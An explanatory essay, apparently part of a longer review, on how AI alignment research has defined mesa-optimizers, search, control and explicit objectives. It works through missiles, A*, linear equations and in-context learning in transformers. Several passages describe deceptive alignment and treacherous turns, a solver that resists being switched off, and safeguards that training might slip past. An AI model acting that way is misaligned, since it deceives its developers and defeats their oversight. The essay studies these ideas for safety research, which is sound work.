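Demski started from Yudkowsky's idea of measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. This is fairly straightforward for selection. If a program tests 1,000 antenna designs and outputs the best, its result is one in a thousand, and anyone can check the list. But a controller such as a guided missile follows only one path. Measuring how improbable its hit was requires imagining the other paths it could have taken and choosing a baseline, such as a missile that flies straight ahead or one that moves its fins at random. The objective may also be open to interpretation, because a controller need not represent one.

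The 2019 definition covers selection and leaves out control. Demski compared five systems to show what this excludes.

| System | How it works | Target represented inside? | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Blocks the opening, with no sensors or moving parts to speak of | No | No |
| Thermostat | Measures the temperature and corrects it | Usually, as a set temperature | No |
| Plant | Responds to its surroundings in many complicated ways | Not apparently | No |
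| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple world model and steers towards it | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Looks ahead through many possible moves and evaluates them | Yes | Yes |

Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps. He was less comfortable excluding systems like plants, which achieve complicated goals in a complicated environment even though no part of them seems to represent those goals. Only the chess program clearly meets the 2019 definition, and he thought systems could be "agent-like" before reaching that level.

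The missile is the most awkward case for the definition. Suppose its target is 3,000 metres to the east and is flying north at 300 metres per second, while the missile flies at 500. To stay level with the target, the missile must also move north at 300 metres per second. Its remaining speed towards the east is

$$\sqrt{500^2 - 300^2} = 400$$

so it will close the gap in 7.5 seconds and hit the target 2,250 metres north of its present position. The formula gives a heading of about 37 degrees north of east. The missile has a world model, since it predicts where the target will be. It also has an explicitly represented objective, which is to reach that target. But it never compares one heading with another, so it is not an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

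Now give the missile a different program, which simulates a flight at every whole degree from 0 to 90, calculates how far each would miss, and picks the heading with the smallest miss. It will also choose 37 degrees. This missile is an optimizer. If a decoy flare fools their sensors, though, both missiles will pursue the flare equally well. (Demski was not sure how real guided missiles work, but his point only needs one that could work by formula.)

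A commenter on Demski's post argued that people search when they do not yet understand a problem well enough to calculate the solution, and that control can be the better method once they do. If a hot tub is at 60°F and should be at 102°F, nobody needs to test different sequences of turning the heater on and off. Control theory can prove that the best answer is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough. Demski replied that search also works best with a good model, as in chess, where the rules are perfectly known. Still, the commenter's argument makes it harder to treat the absence of search as a sign of limited ability, because a system might handle a task so well that it has no need to search.

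### Search inside controllers

Selection and control can occur in the same system. A chess program is a controller when it plays an opponent, because it cannot take back a move. It chooses each move by selection, searching through possible continuations, and trying a bad one uses only computing time. The program succeeds as a selector if it finds the move that scores best in its model of the game, but it succeeds as a controller if it wins. When its model is wrong, a system can succeed as a selector and fail as a controller, as when a robot finds the best route on its map and then drives into a wall that the map does not show.

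*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, a later post on the same theme, illustrates this with a pile of rocks. Someone can choose a rock by comparing the rocks directly on a balance scale, or by weighing each one, recording the results in a spreadsheet and searching the spreadsheet. The direct method only requires a working balance. The spreadsheet method can also fail if the scale drifts, the data is corrupted, or the person matches the chosen entry to the wrong rock. A mesa-optimizer that plans with a world model has the same weakness, so it may choose badly even if it has the right objective.

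Control can also occur inside search. A chess program does not have time to examine every continuation, so it must choose which to examine next, and each choice uses time it cannot recover. Demski noted that some search algorithms model where good candidates are likely to be, and could in principle run another search to decide what to try. A search can also produce a controller, as when gradient descent finds weights for a network that controls a robot.

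All this made Demski doubt that selection and control were two kinds of object. He considered defining selection as optimization in which only the final result matters, and control as optimization in which every step matters. But natural selection, which he was sure was a selection process, did not fit, because it never stops to deliver a final result and each generation has to survive. He ended up suspecting that the terms describe two ways of analysing a system, with selection being about what happens inside it and control about how effective it is in its surroundings.

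One of the paper's authors endorsed the distinction and related it to the paper's terms. A mesa-objective belongs to the internal view, while a behavioral objective, the objective a system appears to pursue, belongs to the external one. The author said the paper had concentrated on selectors because they seemed likely to behave more coherently in unfamiliar situations. A selector given a very different input will still choose an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had little confidence in this argument, and the missile is a reason to doubt it, because its formula works for any target it can catch, including many that its designers never considered.

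The author also admitted that a purely behavioural definition would be better in one respect, because "it is ultimately the behaviour that does the damage". The authors had tried to find one and failed.

A better defence of the paper's approach is that perhaps few of the systems that can do difficult tasks are pure controllers. The same author imagined a rocket that has to find a good target for itself and choose a path that evades countermeasures, and would be somewhat surprised if the best policy for this could work without search. If that is right, the narrow definition will cover most of the powerful systems that people worry about, even though it excludes simple ones. But the author also mentioned OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, another game-playing system, which did well without any built-in search. The author doubted that they had learned to search internally but did not rule it out. Demski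 found the argument possible but "extremely unclear", since nobody had a good account of how sophisticated a system could become without search.

He added that formula-based controllers might survive some attempts to prevent mesa-optimization. If developers tried to discourage search by limiting how much computation a network could do before each action, the limit might exclude the missile that simulates 91 flights but would still allow the one that uses the formula. A safeguard designed for the 2019 definition could therefore select for systems that have a goal and a world model but don't meet that definition.

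Demski thought search was relevant to the danger. He expected a powerful controller without search to be capable of severe misalignment, but not of an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it has an opportunity to act against its developers. As with Bob and Carol, the definition picks out systems with an ability that others lack. Barnett's objection is strongest against people who treat those systems as the whole problem.

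### Mesa-controllers

In August 2020 Demski applied his distinction to learned systems, using the terms "mesa-searchers" and "mesa-controllers". He was responding to *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a LessWrong post about reinforcement-learning agents that seemed to have learned a second, internal reinforcement-learning algorithm. The main evidence was that the agents kept improving at a task after researchers had frozen their weights.

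The experiments used bandit problems, which resemble a choice between slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose one machine pays out 30% of the time and another 70%. A trained network tries both for a while, then settles on the better one. In the next problem the odds may be reversed, and it adapts again. Since its weights do not change, it must track the results in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs.

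Demski at first thought mesa-controllers were less worrying than mesa-searchers, because they do not plan strategically with a world model. He became less sure when he considered learned learning algorithms, which need not search but can adapt to new situations and may find clever behaviour that never appeared in training. He suggested that training might produce one when rewards are rare, since an inner algorithm could give itself more frequent feedback, or when the outer algorithm learns too slowly. Hubinger suggested that it might also happen because the outer algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted, so the network itself has to do any learning needed before it can act well. Mikulik was not convinced that "learning" was the right word for what happens within a single step.

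Shah thought the bandit results were unsurprising, because any good policy responds to what it observes. In his view, a network that keeps track of which machine paid out is no more mysterious than one that tracks the ball in Pong. Demski accepted that the experiments provided only a small amount of evidence. He gave the example of a network that predicts rain. If rainy days always come in pairs, the network only has to learn that fact. If the length of wet spells varies, it has to use recent days to estimate how long the present one will last. If the pattern itself keeps changing, good prediction begins to look like learning, although there is no clear point at which anyone added a learning algorithm. Demski thought there was a spectrum from learning a task to learning how to learn, with no sharp boundary, and he saw no reason to expect AI systems to stop moving along it.

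He concluded that misaligned goals were more likely to be a problem in practice than he had previously thought, but noted that the systems responsible might not count as mesa-optimizers under some definitions. The boundary between mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers may also be unclear. A commenter on the Botvinick post suggested that a network could closely approximate search using parts that only do control.

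## The objection that the definition is too vague

If a network can approximate search using parts that only do control, the definition needs to specify where search begins. The 2019 paper does not do so exactly. Hubinger and colleagues admit that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. They expected that this, together with how little people understand of what happens inside neural networks, would make it hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. It also limits the use of verification software, which can sometimes prove that a network has a stated property, such as giving a photograph the same label after a slight alteration. To prove that a network does no optimization, researchers would first need a formal definition of optimization, and nobody had one. Two years later, on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger still called the concept "notoriously difficult to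 define".

An imprecise word can still be useful. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but people usually agree on who is bald. The objection is serious only where two reasonable readings of the definition lead to opposite classifications of systems people actually build.

### How much comparison counts as search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 LessWrong post, describes search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best one. In this account, a process is more "search-like" the more candidates it considers. The post's central examples are gradient descent and A*, and its central counterexample is a thermostat.

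A* is a standard method for finding a shortest path. It keeps a list of places it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to reach place $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose a robot stands on a large open grid and its target is five squares to the east. If the estimate is always zero, A* explores all 41 squares that are fewer than five steps away before it gets to the target. If the estimate is exactly right, it explores only the 5 squares on the straight line, counting the one where the robot starts. It still scores the squares on either side, but never goes into them. The program is the same in both cases, yet with a perfect estimate there is hardly any search left. As the post's author put it, an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control, because it never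 considers a worse action.

A commenter pointed out that developers could build a few steps of gradient descent into a network's operation to help it search more efficiently. The author replied that five steps in a space with a billion dimensions would not make a program very search-like, because nearly all the optimization would come from whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. This reply raises some doubt about Universal Planning Networks, which the 2019 paper counts as optimizers, because they also take a fixed number of gradient steps. They start from a random plan, so the starting point doesn't help them, but training has shaped the distance they try to reduce.

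NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, suggest asking where the optimization comes from. A process that finds one solution among $2^N$ candidates has done $N$ bits of optimization. Suppose a robot has 1,024 possible plans. Its learned heuristics discard all but 4, then it predicts the results of those 4 and picks the best. The full selection takes 10 bits, of which the heuristics supply 8 and the comparison supplies 2. Comparing the three or four alternatives that Barnett thought people consider would also supply at most 2 bits.

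The 2019 definition sets no minimum, so this robot qualifies. One of the paper's authors, replying to a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, called whether a system qualifies a question of degree. Heuristics alone can do fairly well in a varied environment, and performance keeps improving as a system does more optimization. Whether a network "performs something like a tree search" therefore depends on where one sets the threshold.

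They were discussing AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The paper's author believed that the network still played at about the level of an International Master without the tree search, and suspected that it did some searching internally. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* guesses that it does not, although training the network to imitate the results of a search might make it go wrong in similar ways. A sharper definition would not have resolved the disagreement, which was mainly about what the network computes.

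If comparing many candidates were enough to count as search, nearly every network in use would be a mesa-optimizer, and the term would distinguish very little. In its last step, an image classifier with 1,000 labels compares 1,000 scores, far more than the maze planner's 27 plans. A language model that always picks the likeliest next piece of text compares tens of thousands. Hubinger and colleagues did not intend the term to apply this broadly, and NicholasKees and janus share that intuition. A classifier narrows a huge range of possible images down to one label, but this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that people worry about.

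The best way to exclude the classifier is to look at how each system produces its scores. The maze planner predicts where each plan ends and applies the same test for redness to every end point. The classifier computes its score for "dog" directly from the photograph, using weights that training has tuned for that label, rather than putting every label through a common test. This distinction seems right, but it adds a condition that the 2019 wording doesn't contain. It also leaves the DQN agent that puzzled Mikulik a borderline case, because the agent may predict rewards without working out where its moves lead.

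### Finding the best option without listing the options

A program can also find an optimum without trying any candidates. Suppose the running cost of a machine depends on two settings, $x$ and $y$:

$$C(x,y) = x^2 + xy + y^2 - 4x - 5y + 8$$

Gradient descent would approach the lowest cost in steps, passing through worse pairs of settings on the way. But the cost is lowest where the slope in each direction is zero, which gives two equations:

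$$2x + y = 4 \qquad x + 2y = 5$$

Gauss-Jordan elimination solves equations like these by combining them until each contains only one unknown. Halving the first equation and subtracting it from the second leaves $1.5y = 3$, so $y$ is 2 and $x$ is 1. These settings give a cost of 1, the lowest possible. The method never produced a worse pair of settings that it then had to reject.

A 2022 post objected to the alignment researcher John Wentworth's broad use of "search" for a process that takes an objective from a wide class and returns a plan that does well on it. The post gave the example of Gauss-Jordan elimination, which it said would be strange to call a search algorithm. Another commenter complained that Wentworth's description seemed to cover lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems, and that the arguments for mesa-optimization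 are about general problem solving. By that test Gauss-Jordan elimination is borderline, because it can handle any set of linear equations but nothing else.

A network that calculated its best action in this way could pursue an objective as reliably as one that compared actions. The 2019 definition would exclude it for the same reason it excludes the missile that steers by formula. This is a gap in what the definition covers, but the wording makes the exclusion fairly clear, because "searching through a search space" is an odd description of solving two equations.

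Searches that never list a whole solution are harder to classify. Suppose someone planning a trip wants the cheapest combination of flight, hotel and train, with 10 of each to choose from. There are 1,000 possible trips, but if the choices don't affect each other, she can find the cheapest flight, hotel and train separately. She checks 30 prices and never compares one complete trip with another.

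NicholasKees and janus argue that people often search over constraints or subproblems when there are too many solutions to consider directly. Any good plan for a long journey will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. A chess player may search over threats rather than moves, because every successful plan has to deal with the threats. Strong players also remember positions as familiar groups of pieces, so even a candidate that represents a position may leave out most of the detail on the board.

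Wentworth considered this kind of thinking an advanced form of search. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* says that people solving problems evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly, and calls their reasoning "not very search-like". The two readings therefore differ on humans, the 2019 paper's main analogy. Wentworth's reading fits the 2019 definition better here, because the definition's list of possible candidates ends with "or similar" and can easily include threats and flights.

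The definition is even harder to apply to a trained network. A researcher might look inside the network for complete plans with scores attached, find none, and wrongly conclude that it does not search. The objective could be just as hard to spot, because a game-playing network's routine for finding threats may never refer to winning.

### What "explicitly represented" requires

In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a commenter guessed that a person's objective function is encoded in the connections of some neural network in the brain, and asked Barnett whether only a function written in symbols would count as explicit. Barnett conceded that if the brain continuously trains its heuristics against a criterion stored in another network, this is a bit like having an objective function. He still wouldn't call it explicit, because he didn't think anyone could easily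 extract it.

Hubinger evidently uses the word more loosely. When he discussed Filan's mislabelled maze program on AXRP, he warned that models are not necessarily built so that their objectives are easy to extract, and that researchers might need tools to really understand what a model was doing. He still took the program to have a mesa-objective.

An idea from cognitive science helps explain the disagreement. In 1990 David Kirsh proposed that how explicit information is depends on how much computation a particular user needs to extract it. The numeral "5" is more explicit than "the fifth root of 3125", because most people have to work out the root. The phrase is more explicit for someone who has memorized the powers of 5 and can recall the answer at once.

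Barnett's user is a researcher examining the network from outside. But the definition concerns an objective represented within the system and used by the system's own search. Suppose a network scores plans for redness with a million weights that no researcher can interpret. If its search can score any plan with one quick calculation, the objective is still readily available to that search. This seems to be the better reading of the definition. Barnett's reading matters more for Shah's idea of finding the objective in the weights and checking it.

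"Represented" can also be stricter than it looks. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses Dennett's story of a designer who complained about a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the program corresponded to that thought. Cummins suggests that the program might evaluate moves with its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it found no other good move. If its scoring favoured aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it would reach the queen too soon. Or it might try to control the centre so poorly that good opponents could draw the queen out, in which case, Cummins remarks, the early queen is really the opponent's goal. In the 2019 terms, getting the queen out early is at most a behavioral objective of such a program, since no search inside it scores moves on that basis.

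Cummins also considers a program that contains an instruction to bring out the queen early in the game. He argues that the program would execute this rule without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it without representing a rule about stretching. To represent the rule, the program would have to hold it as data that it could use in reasoning. (*Mental Explicitness*, a later philosophical paper, criticizes both the classical computational account of explicit content and a procedural one, so philosophers have had as much trouble with the word as alignment researchers.)

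Cummins was writing about knowledge and belief, but his distinction raises a problem for objectives too. The maze planner executes the function `redness` and never consults it as data. TreeQN likewise runs its predicted states through weights that estimate reward. If only data counted, neither system would explicitly represent its objective. A Universal Planning Network would come closer, because it holds its encoded goal as data and compares its plans with that goal. Since the paper offers TreeQN as a concrete example of an optimizer, weights that score options must be enough to explicitly represent an objective, though the paper's wording makes this less clear than its examples do.

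### Fixed and supplied objectives

The maze planner searches for red things because `redness` is built into it. A programmer could instead write a planner that searches for whatever scores well on a function the user supplies. It is less obvious that this planner has an objective of its own.

Participants in one forum disagreed over a similar point about GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. One side argued that anything is an optimizer while it is searching for a way to accomplish an objective. On this view, GPT-4 would optimize more or less whatever it was prompted to, and usually nothing otherwise. That side argued that this didn't disqualify GPT-4, because gradient descent also works on whatever function it receives and the paper clearly counts it as an optimizer, and because people don't optimize all the time either.

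The other side answered that "gradient descent" can mean two things. The general method takes both a model $f$ and an objective $o$, while a particular training run has its objective fixed in advance:

$$\mathrm{GD}(f, o) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GD}_o(f)$$

A training run has a base objective, but the general training method can optimize many things and has no objective of its own. The terms "base objective" and "mesa-objective" therefore make sense only for algorithms with a fixed objective. On this view, GPT-4 was not a mesa-optimizer because it resembled the general method.

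This is a good account of how the paper uses its terms, but it is too strict to fit all the paper's examples. A Universal Planning Network, for example, receives a new goal image with each task. Hubinger was also willing to treat a person who starts a game of Go as the same optimizer with a different objective. And one can always describe a planner that accepts goals as having the fixed objective of doing well on whatever goal it receives.

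Still, whether an objective is built in or supplied by a user affects what can go wrong. The paper's warning about pseudo-alignment concerns an objective that the model learns in training and carries into new situations. If one user supplies `redness`, that objective need not carry over to the next user's task. But the model keeps its learned way of turning requests into scoring rules, which can be wrong. A model trained only in mazes with red doors might turn "go to the door" into a test for redness and then search skilfully for a red ball instead. It would make the same mistake as a planner with `redness` built in, even though it had no lasting objective about red things.

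This ambiguity affects which real systems count as mesa-optimizers. A language model that searches only when a prompt gives it an objective counts on one reading but not on the other. The reading that allows supplied objectives seems more useful, provided that people then ask which parts of the objective came from the user and which from training.

### Containing an optimizer and being one

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that tasks involving humans may encourage mesa-optimization, because a system that can reason about how people optimize could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. One reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* objected that a system that can reason about photosynthesis cannot photosynthesize, but allowed that optimization might be different because it is so generic.

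Another commenter objected that a system like this would contain an optimizer without being one. It would have optimization machinery and a policy for when to use it, sometimes to predict what other people would do and sometimes to make plans. One of the paper's authors replied that the model would have learned all of this and could use its internal machinery in any way. This reply distinguishes the case from hand-written search, but it doesn't explain why search in one part of the model should make the whole model an optimizer.

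For example, suppose a driver-assistance model predicts where pedestrians will go. It detects a woman walking towards a station, compares the routes she could take, picks the shortest, and warns the driver that she will cross at the corner. The model searches internally and scores the routes by an explicit criterion, their length. But it uses the search to predict her route, not to shorten her walk. If she prefers a longer route in the shade, the model will make a bad prediction, and nothing in its search would lead it to steer her back to the shorter one.

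Read literally, the definition of an optimizer covers this model. But the paper describes the mesa-objective as the criterion by which a mesa-optimizer chooses between "different possible outputs". This suggests a narrower reading, which counts a search only if the candidate it selects becomes the system's output. The model would then not qualify, because its output is the warning and the route is only a step towards it. Critics have made a related complaint, that search is often a harmless intermediate step in a calculation, whereas the paper treats the objective of an inner search as if it must govern everything a model does. The narrower reading fits the paper's concerns better than the literal one.

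Even this test does not always give a clear answer. A language model that continues the written record of a chess game might look ahead for White's best move and then print it. The model seems to qualify, because it selects its output by what is good for White. On the next turn it has to predict Black's move, and the criterion becomes what is good for Black. If a mesa-objective can change, the model alternates between two, but if it must stay fixed, the model either has none or has the real objective of predicting the game.

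### Solving a problem and steering the world

Joar Skalse, another of the paper's authors, described a more general form of this distinction in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). In one sense, an optimizer solves a computational optimization problem. A linear program solver can work out which mix of bread and cakes earns a bakery the most from a limited supply of flour. In the other sense, an optimizer pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do.

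Skalse pointed out that running an optimization algorithm and steering the environment don't always go together. If someone connected the linear program solver to a robot's controls, there would be no reason to expect its answers to steer the robot towards anything in particular. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that stores what it has learned in a table learns to steer its environment reliably, but Skalse says that it does not run an optimization algorithm internally. Such agents commonly store a value for each action and take the action with the highest value. If choosing the highest-valued action doesn't count as optimization, it is hard to see why it should make a DQN agent an optimizer, as Mikulik thought plausible. Two of the paper's five authors therefore seem to have used different criteria for what counts as an optimizer.

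The 2019 definition covers systems that solve problems, but the paper's warnings are mostly about systems that steer towards an objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that their worry is ultimately about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They connect this worry to the definition by assuming that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, though they add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

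Skalse thought that some arguments about AI risk moved from solving to steering without explaining how one leads to the other. His main example came from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a program that is very good at searching for solutions might plan to acquire more computing power and eliminate anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse saw no reason why a powerful solver would start choosing its outputs for their effects on the world.

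A commenter supplied part of the missing explanation. A solver may not turn itself into a system that steers, but gradient descent can change it from outside, so a network might first solve problems internally and learn to steer later in training. The commenter also thought that solving was enough for pseudo-alignment, because every search has an objective and that objective could be wrong. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective later, probably also required steering.

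Another commenter argued that there are no pure solvers, because every program runs on a physical machine and affects its surroundings. Others replied that affecting something is not the same as optimizing it. A program that looks for the shortest route through a list of cities will warm the room slightly, but it doesn't choose routes by how much they warm it. Skalse compared a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first might even be the better solver. He accepted that the distinction could fail in particular cases and thought people should check for this carefully. That seems right, and the distinction is clear enough to be useful in most of the cases they discussed.

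### Reasoning written out before an answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder to say what "internally" means. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, and NicholasKees and janus point out that information in a transformer can only move upwards through the layers. This puts a hard limit on how many sequential steps the network can use to predict a single token, so a long search would not fit. But the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back when it produces later tokens.

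Suppose a user asks such a model for a route to the door in maze C. The model writes that the left arm ends at a blue door and the right arm ends at a red ball, then writes that it should go left. The text contains two candidate routes, a prediction about each, and a choice between them based on the user's goal. But the computation that produced any one token may not have included the whole comparison.

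A search carried out in written reasoning is internal if the system is the model as it runs from the question to the final answer, but not if the system is the network as it computes one token. Hubinger and colleagues did not discuss written reasoning, but what they wrote about memory supports treating the whole run as the system. They expected mesa-optimization to be easier for a model that could save and recall information, because it would have more time to complete its computations. Their simplest example was a recurrent network, and written reasoning can also store information for later steps, in words. In Barnett's example of explicit optimization, the person with a spreadsheet also does much of the search outside their head.

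The text does have to affect the choice. A model might choose the left arm immediately and then write a comparison that doesn't affect its answer. To test this, researchers could change the text so that the left arm ends at a wall, and see whether the model still goes left.

It also matters whether a developer wrote the search or the model learned it in training. A developer might write a script that asks a model for 16 answers, scores them and returns the best. The script and the model together form an optimizer, but not a mesa-optimizer, because the developer wrote the search. A model that lists and compares options in its own reasoning does so because of its training, even if a prompt encouraged it, so the term fits it much better.

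Under this reading, a language model could be a mesa-optimizer even if it never completes a search while computing any one token. Its objective might be unusually easy to read, since it may appear in the text. But the weights still determine which options the model generates and how it evaluates them, and the text may not mention everything that influences those evaluations.

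## Definitions proposed since 2019

Some critics of the 2019 definition have described the internal process differently, and others have looked instead at what a system does. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, still counts a formal definition of optimization among its core research problems. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* says people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

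### Hubinger's 2020 terminology

Hubinger kept the requirement of search. In 2020 he published a set of definitions in which inner alignment still concerned only mesa-optimizers, and he added terms for systems that pursue the wrong thing without being mesa-optimizers. Demski restated the set in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a later post that proposed changes to it:

- An agent is impact aligned if it does not take actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
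- It is intent aligned if the best policy for its behavioral objective would be impact aligned.
- It is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioral objective even in situations unlike those in training.
- It is objective robust if the best policy for its behavioral objective would be impact aligned with the base objective.
- A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the best policy for its mesa-objective would be impact aligned with the base objective.
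- An objective is outer aligned if every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned.

The terms form a chain of implications:

$$\text{inner alignment} \Rightarrow \text{objective robustness}$$

$$\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{objective robustness} \Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}$$

$$\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} \Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}$$

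The top line depends on the assumption that a mesa-optimizer's behaviour will reflect the objective it searches with. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model that never searches can still be objective robust. In maze C, which has a blue door and a red ball, the planner that scores plans by redness fails at both inner alignment and objective robustness. The rule that heads for red fails only at objective robustness, since it has no mesa-objective. In maze D the rule also lacks capability robustness, because it appears to seek red things but gets stuck at the junction and can't reach one.

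This gives Barnett's key-chasing network a place in the scheme without changing what a mesa-optimizer is. The weak point is the behavioral objective, which Hubinger defined as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, and one critic found it unclear what "perfect" could mean. In mazes A and B, for example, the planner's behaviour fits both "reach a door" and "reach something red". Suppose a tester settles on doors and then measures capability robustness in maze C. The planner scores badly, but this doesn't measure its skill, because it was never looking for doors. A commenter on Demski's post made the same argument more generally.

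Demski objected that intent alignment should concern what a system is trying to do, while a behavioral objective depends on what the system brings about, which left little reason to separate intent from impact. He proposed defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective instead. Inner and outer alignment together would then imply intent alignment directly, which is how many people already thought of the pair. Objective robustness would no longer be part of the chain of implications, which Demski called "a bit of a shame", and the new chain would apply only to systems that have a mesa-objective. One commenter, who did not expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice, wanted a notion of intent that also covered messy collections of competing heuristics and proxies. The commenter argued that humans could not act intentionally if doing so required a mesa-objective.

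Another suggestion was to find the mesa-objective by putting the agent in every possible environment and keeping only the objectives that fit its actions in all of them. A mathematical result shows that if the states and actions are finite and the agent acts optimally, an experimenter who can vary the environment at will can recover its reward function, up to a change of scale and zero point. But this approach would no longer test whether the agent searches internally. A lookup table that copied a planner's actions in every environment would have the same mesa-objective as the planner, although it never searches.

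The phrase "inner alignment" also changed in meaning. Shah uses it for any case in which a system starts behaving as though it had a different objective when circumstances change, whatever is going on inside it. Wentworth counts a failure as one of inner alignment only if training did not fully optimize the system, so that the fault already reduces performance in the training environment. On his view, masturbation qualifies because it was available while evolution shaped human desires, but contraception does not, because it did not exist then and evolution could not select against it.

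The meaning of "mesa-optimizer" has been no more stable. Shah once argued that if deep learning produces a general AI, it will do so by mesa-optimization. A reader asked about a large trained model with a separate interface for giving it tasks, which might be a general AI but did not seem to involve mesa-optimization. Shah agreed that it did not fit the 2019 definition, but said he disliked that definition and usually meant by the term only that running the model carries out some kind of reasoning. Hubinger kept the narrower sense. On AXRP in 2021, he defended defining the term by mechanism, partly on the grounds that this supports arguments a looser definition would not.

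### General-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth changed what "search" requires by defining general-purpose search by its input, a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, and its output, a plan that does well on it. He had found that people who doubted his ideas about search in trained networks were picturing "babble and prune", in which a system generates whole candidates and discards the bad ones.

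Wentworth's example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Suppose her week has 40 time slots and there are 12 stores, which makes 480 combinations. Only 3 slots are free on her calendar, and she needs the one just before she goes home so that she can get frozen food to the freezer. This rules out 468 combinations without her looking at any of them individually, and from the remaining 12 she picks the store nearest to where she will be. Wentworth uses the score of the finished plan to judge whether the search succeeded, but the search itself may work mostly on constraints and subproblems.

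He cares most that such a search is retargetable, meaning that it will work towards a different goal if given one. For example, a route-finder looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself to find a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento as part of that task. The search can also produce its own heuristics by problem relaxation, which means temporarily ignoring some constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit helps the search choose which passages to try first in the real maze. The same heuristic works for many different exits. Heuristics like this depend on the environment much more than on the goal, so a search that uses them can be both efficient and general.

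Unlike the 2019 definition, Wentworth's notion admits a process that never lists complete candidates. But it excludes the maze planner with `redness` built in, which the 2019 definition includes, because that program accepts only one goal. A version that accepts any scoring function comes closer to fitting Wentworth's notion, although it still plans only three moves in a small maze.

Commenters doubted that one could entirely avoid listing candidates. A person can ask a computer which stores are open, but the computer still has to go through a database. Wentworth accepted that generating and testing candidates is fine for small subproblems, but said that most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones. Another commenter suggested the term "general-purpose planning", since "search" brings certain algorithms to mind. Wentworth wanted readers to think of those algorithms, because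 his point was that methods such as A* don't look like babble and prune either.

The main objection to the definition is that it admits too much, as Gauss-Jordan elimination illustrates. Oliver Sourbut would call a similar calculation, inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, a powerful heuristic, and reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals. A skilled person might consider only one proposal and accept it, but this would still count as search because she could have rejected it. This change is useful because it separates deliberating from calculating without setting a minimum number of candidates. It also brings back something close to the scoring that the 2019 definition required.

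*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a 2023 post, further loosens the requirement of internal search. Its example is a chess player whose quick judgments come from years of play, often including slower analysis that involved working through a tree of moves. The post calls these judgments heuristics that approximate optimization or developed under it, and suggests that mesa-optimization in current networks might look similar. This may well be realistic, but a definition would also have to specify how close the approximation must be, since nearly every useful heuristic gives some of the same answers as a search.

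### Learning inside a forward pass

Machine-learning researchers have also used "mesa-optimization" in a more specific sense. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence comes to run a small learning algorithm during the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output, with its weights fixed). This algorithm fits a simple model to the items seen so far and uses it to predict the next one.

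In the simplest case the small model multiplies each item $s_{t'}$ by $\Phi$ to predict the following item. The transformer chooses $\Phi$ to reduce

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \frac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

which is the squared error on the sequence so far. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and $\Phi$ starts at 1. The error is 2.5 and its slope is −5, so a step of 0.1 times the slope takes $\Phi$ to 1.5, and the model predicts 6 for the next number. A second step takes $\Phi$ to 1.75 and the prediction to 7. The right answer is 8. Throughout this, the transformer's own weights stay the same, and $\Phi$ exists only in its activations.

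Von Oswald and colleagues took the term from Hubinger and colleagues to stress that the algorithm comes from training and not from the network's design, and they call $L_t$ the mesa-objective. They report finding such a process in transformers trained on artificial sequences. It matches much of the 2019 definition, since it is internal and learned and its objective can be written down exactly. But the candidates are settings of a small predictor instead of actions or plans, and the mesa-optimizer is a mechanism spanning several layers instead of the whole network. The objective is also prediction error, much like the loss that trained the transformer, so there is little room for the conflict between objectives that Hubinger and colleagues warned about.

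It is also doubtful whether the objective is "explicitly represented". Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer, with suitable weights, can change its activations exactly as a gradient step on $L_t$ would, without computing the error itself. They also designed a "mesa-layer" that solves the fitting problem outright. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, it would go straight to $\Phi = 2$, apart from a small correction it adds to help it generalize. This is more like the elimination method for finding a machine's cheapest settings than like search, and the researchers built it in, so training did not have to discover it.

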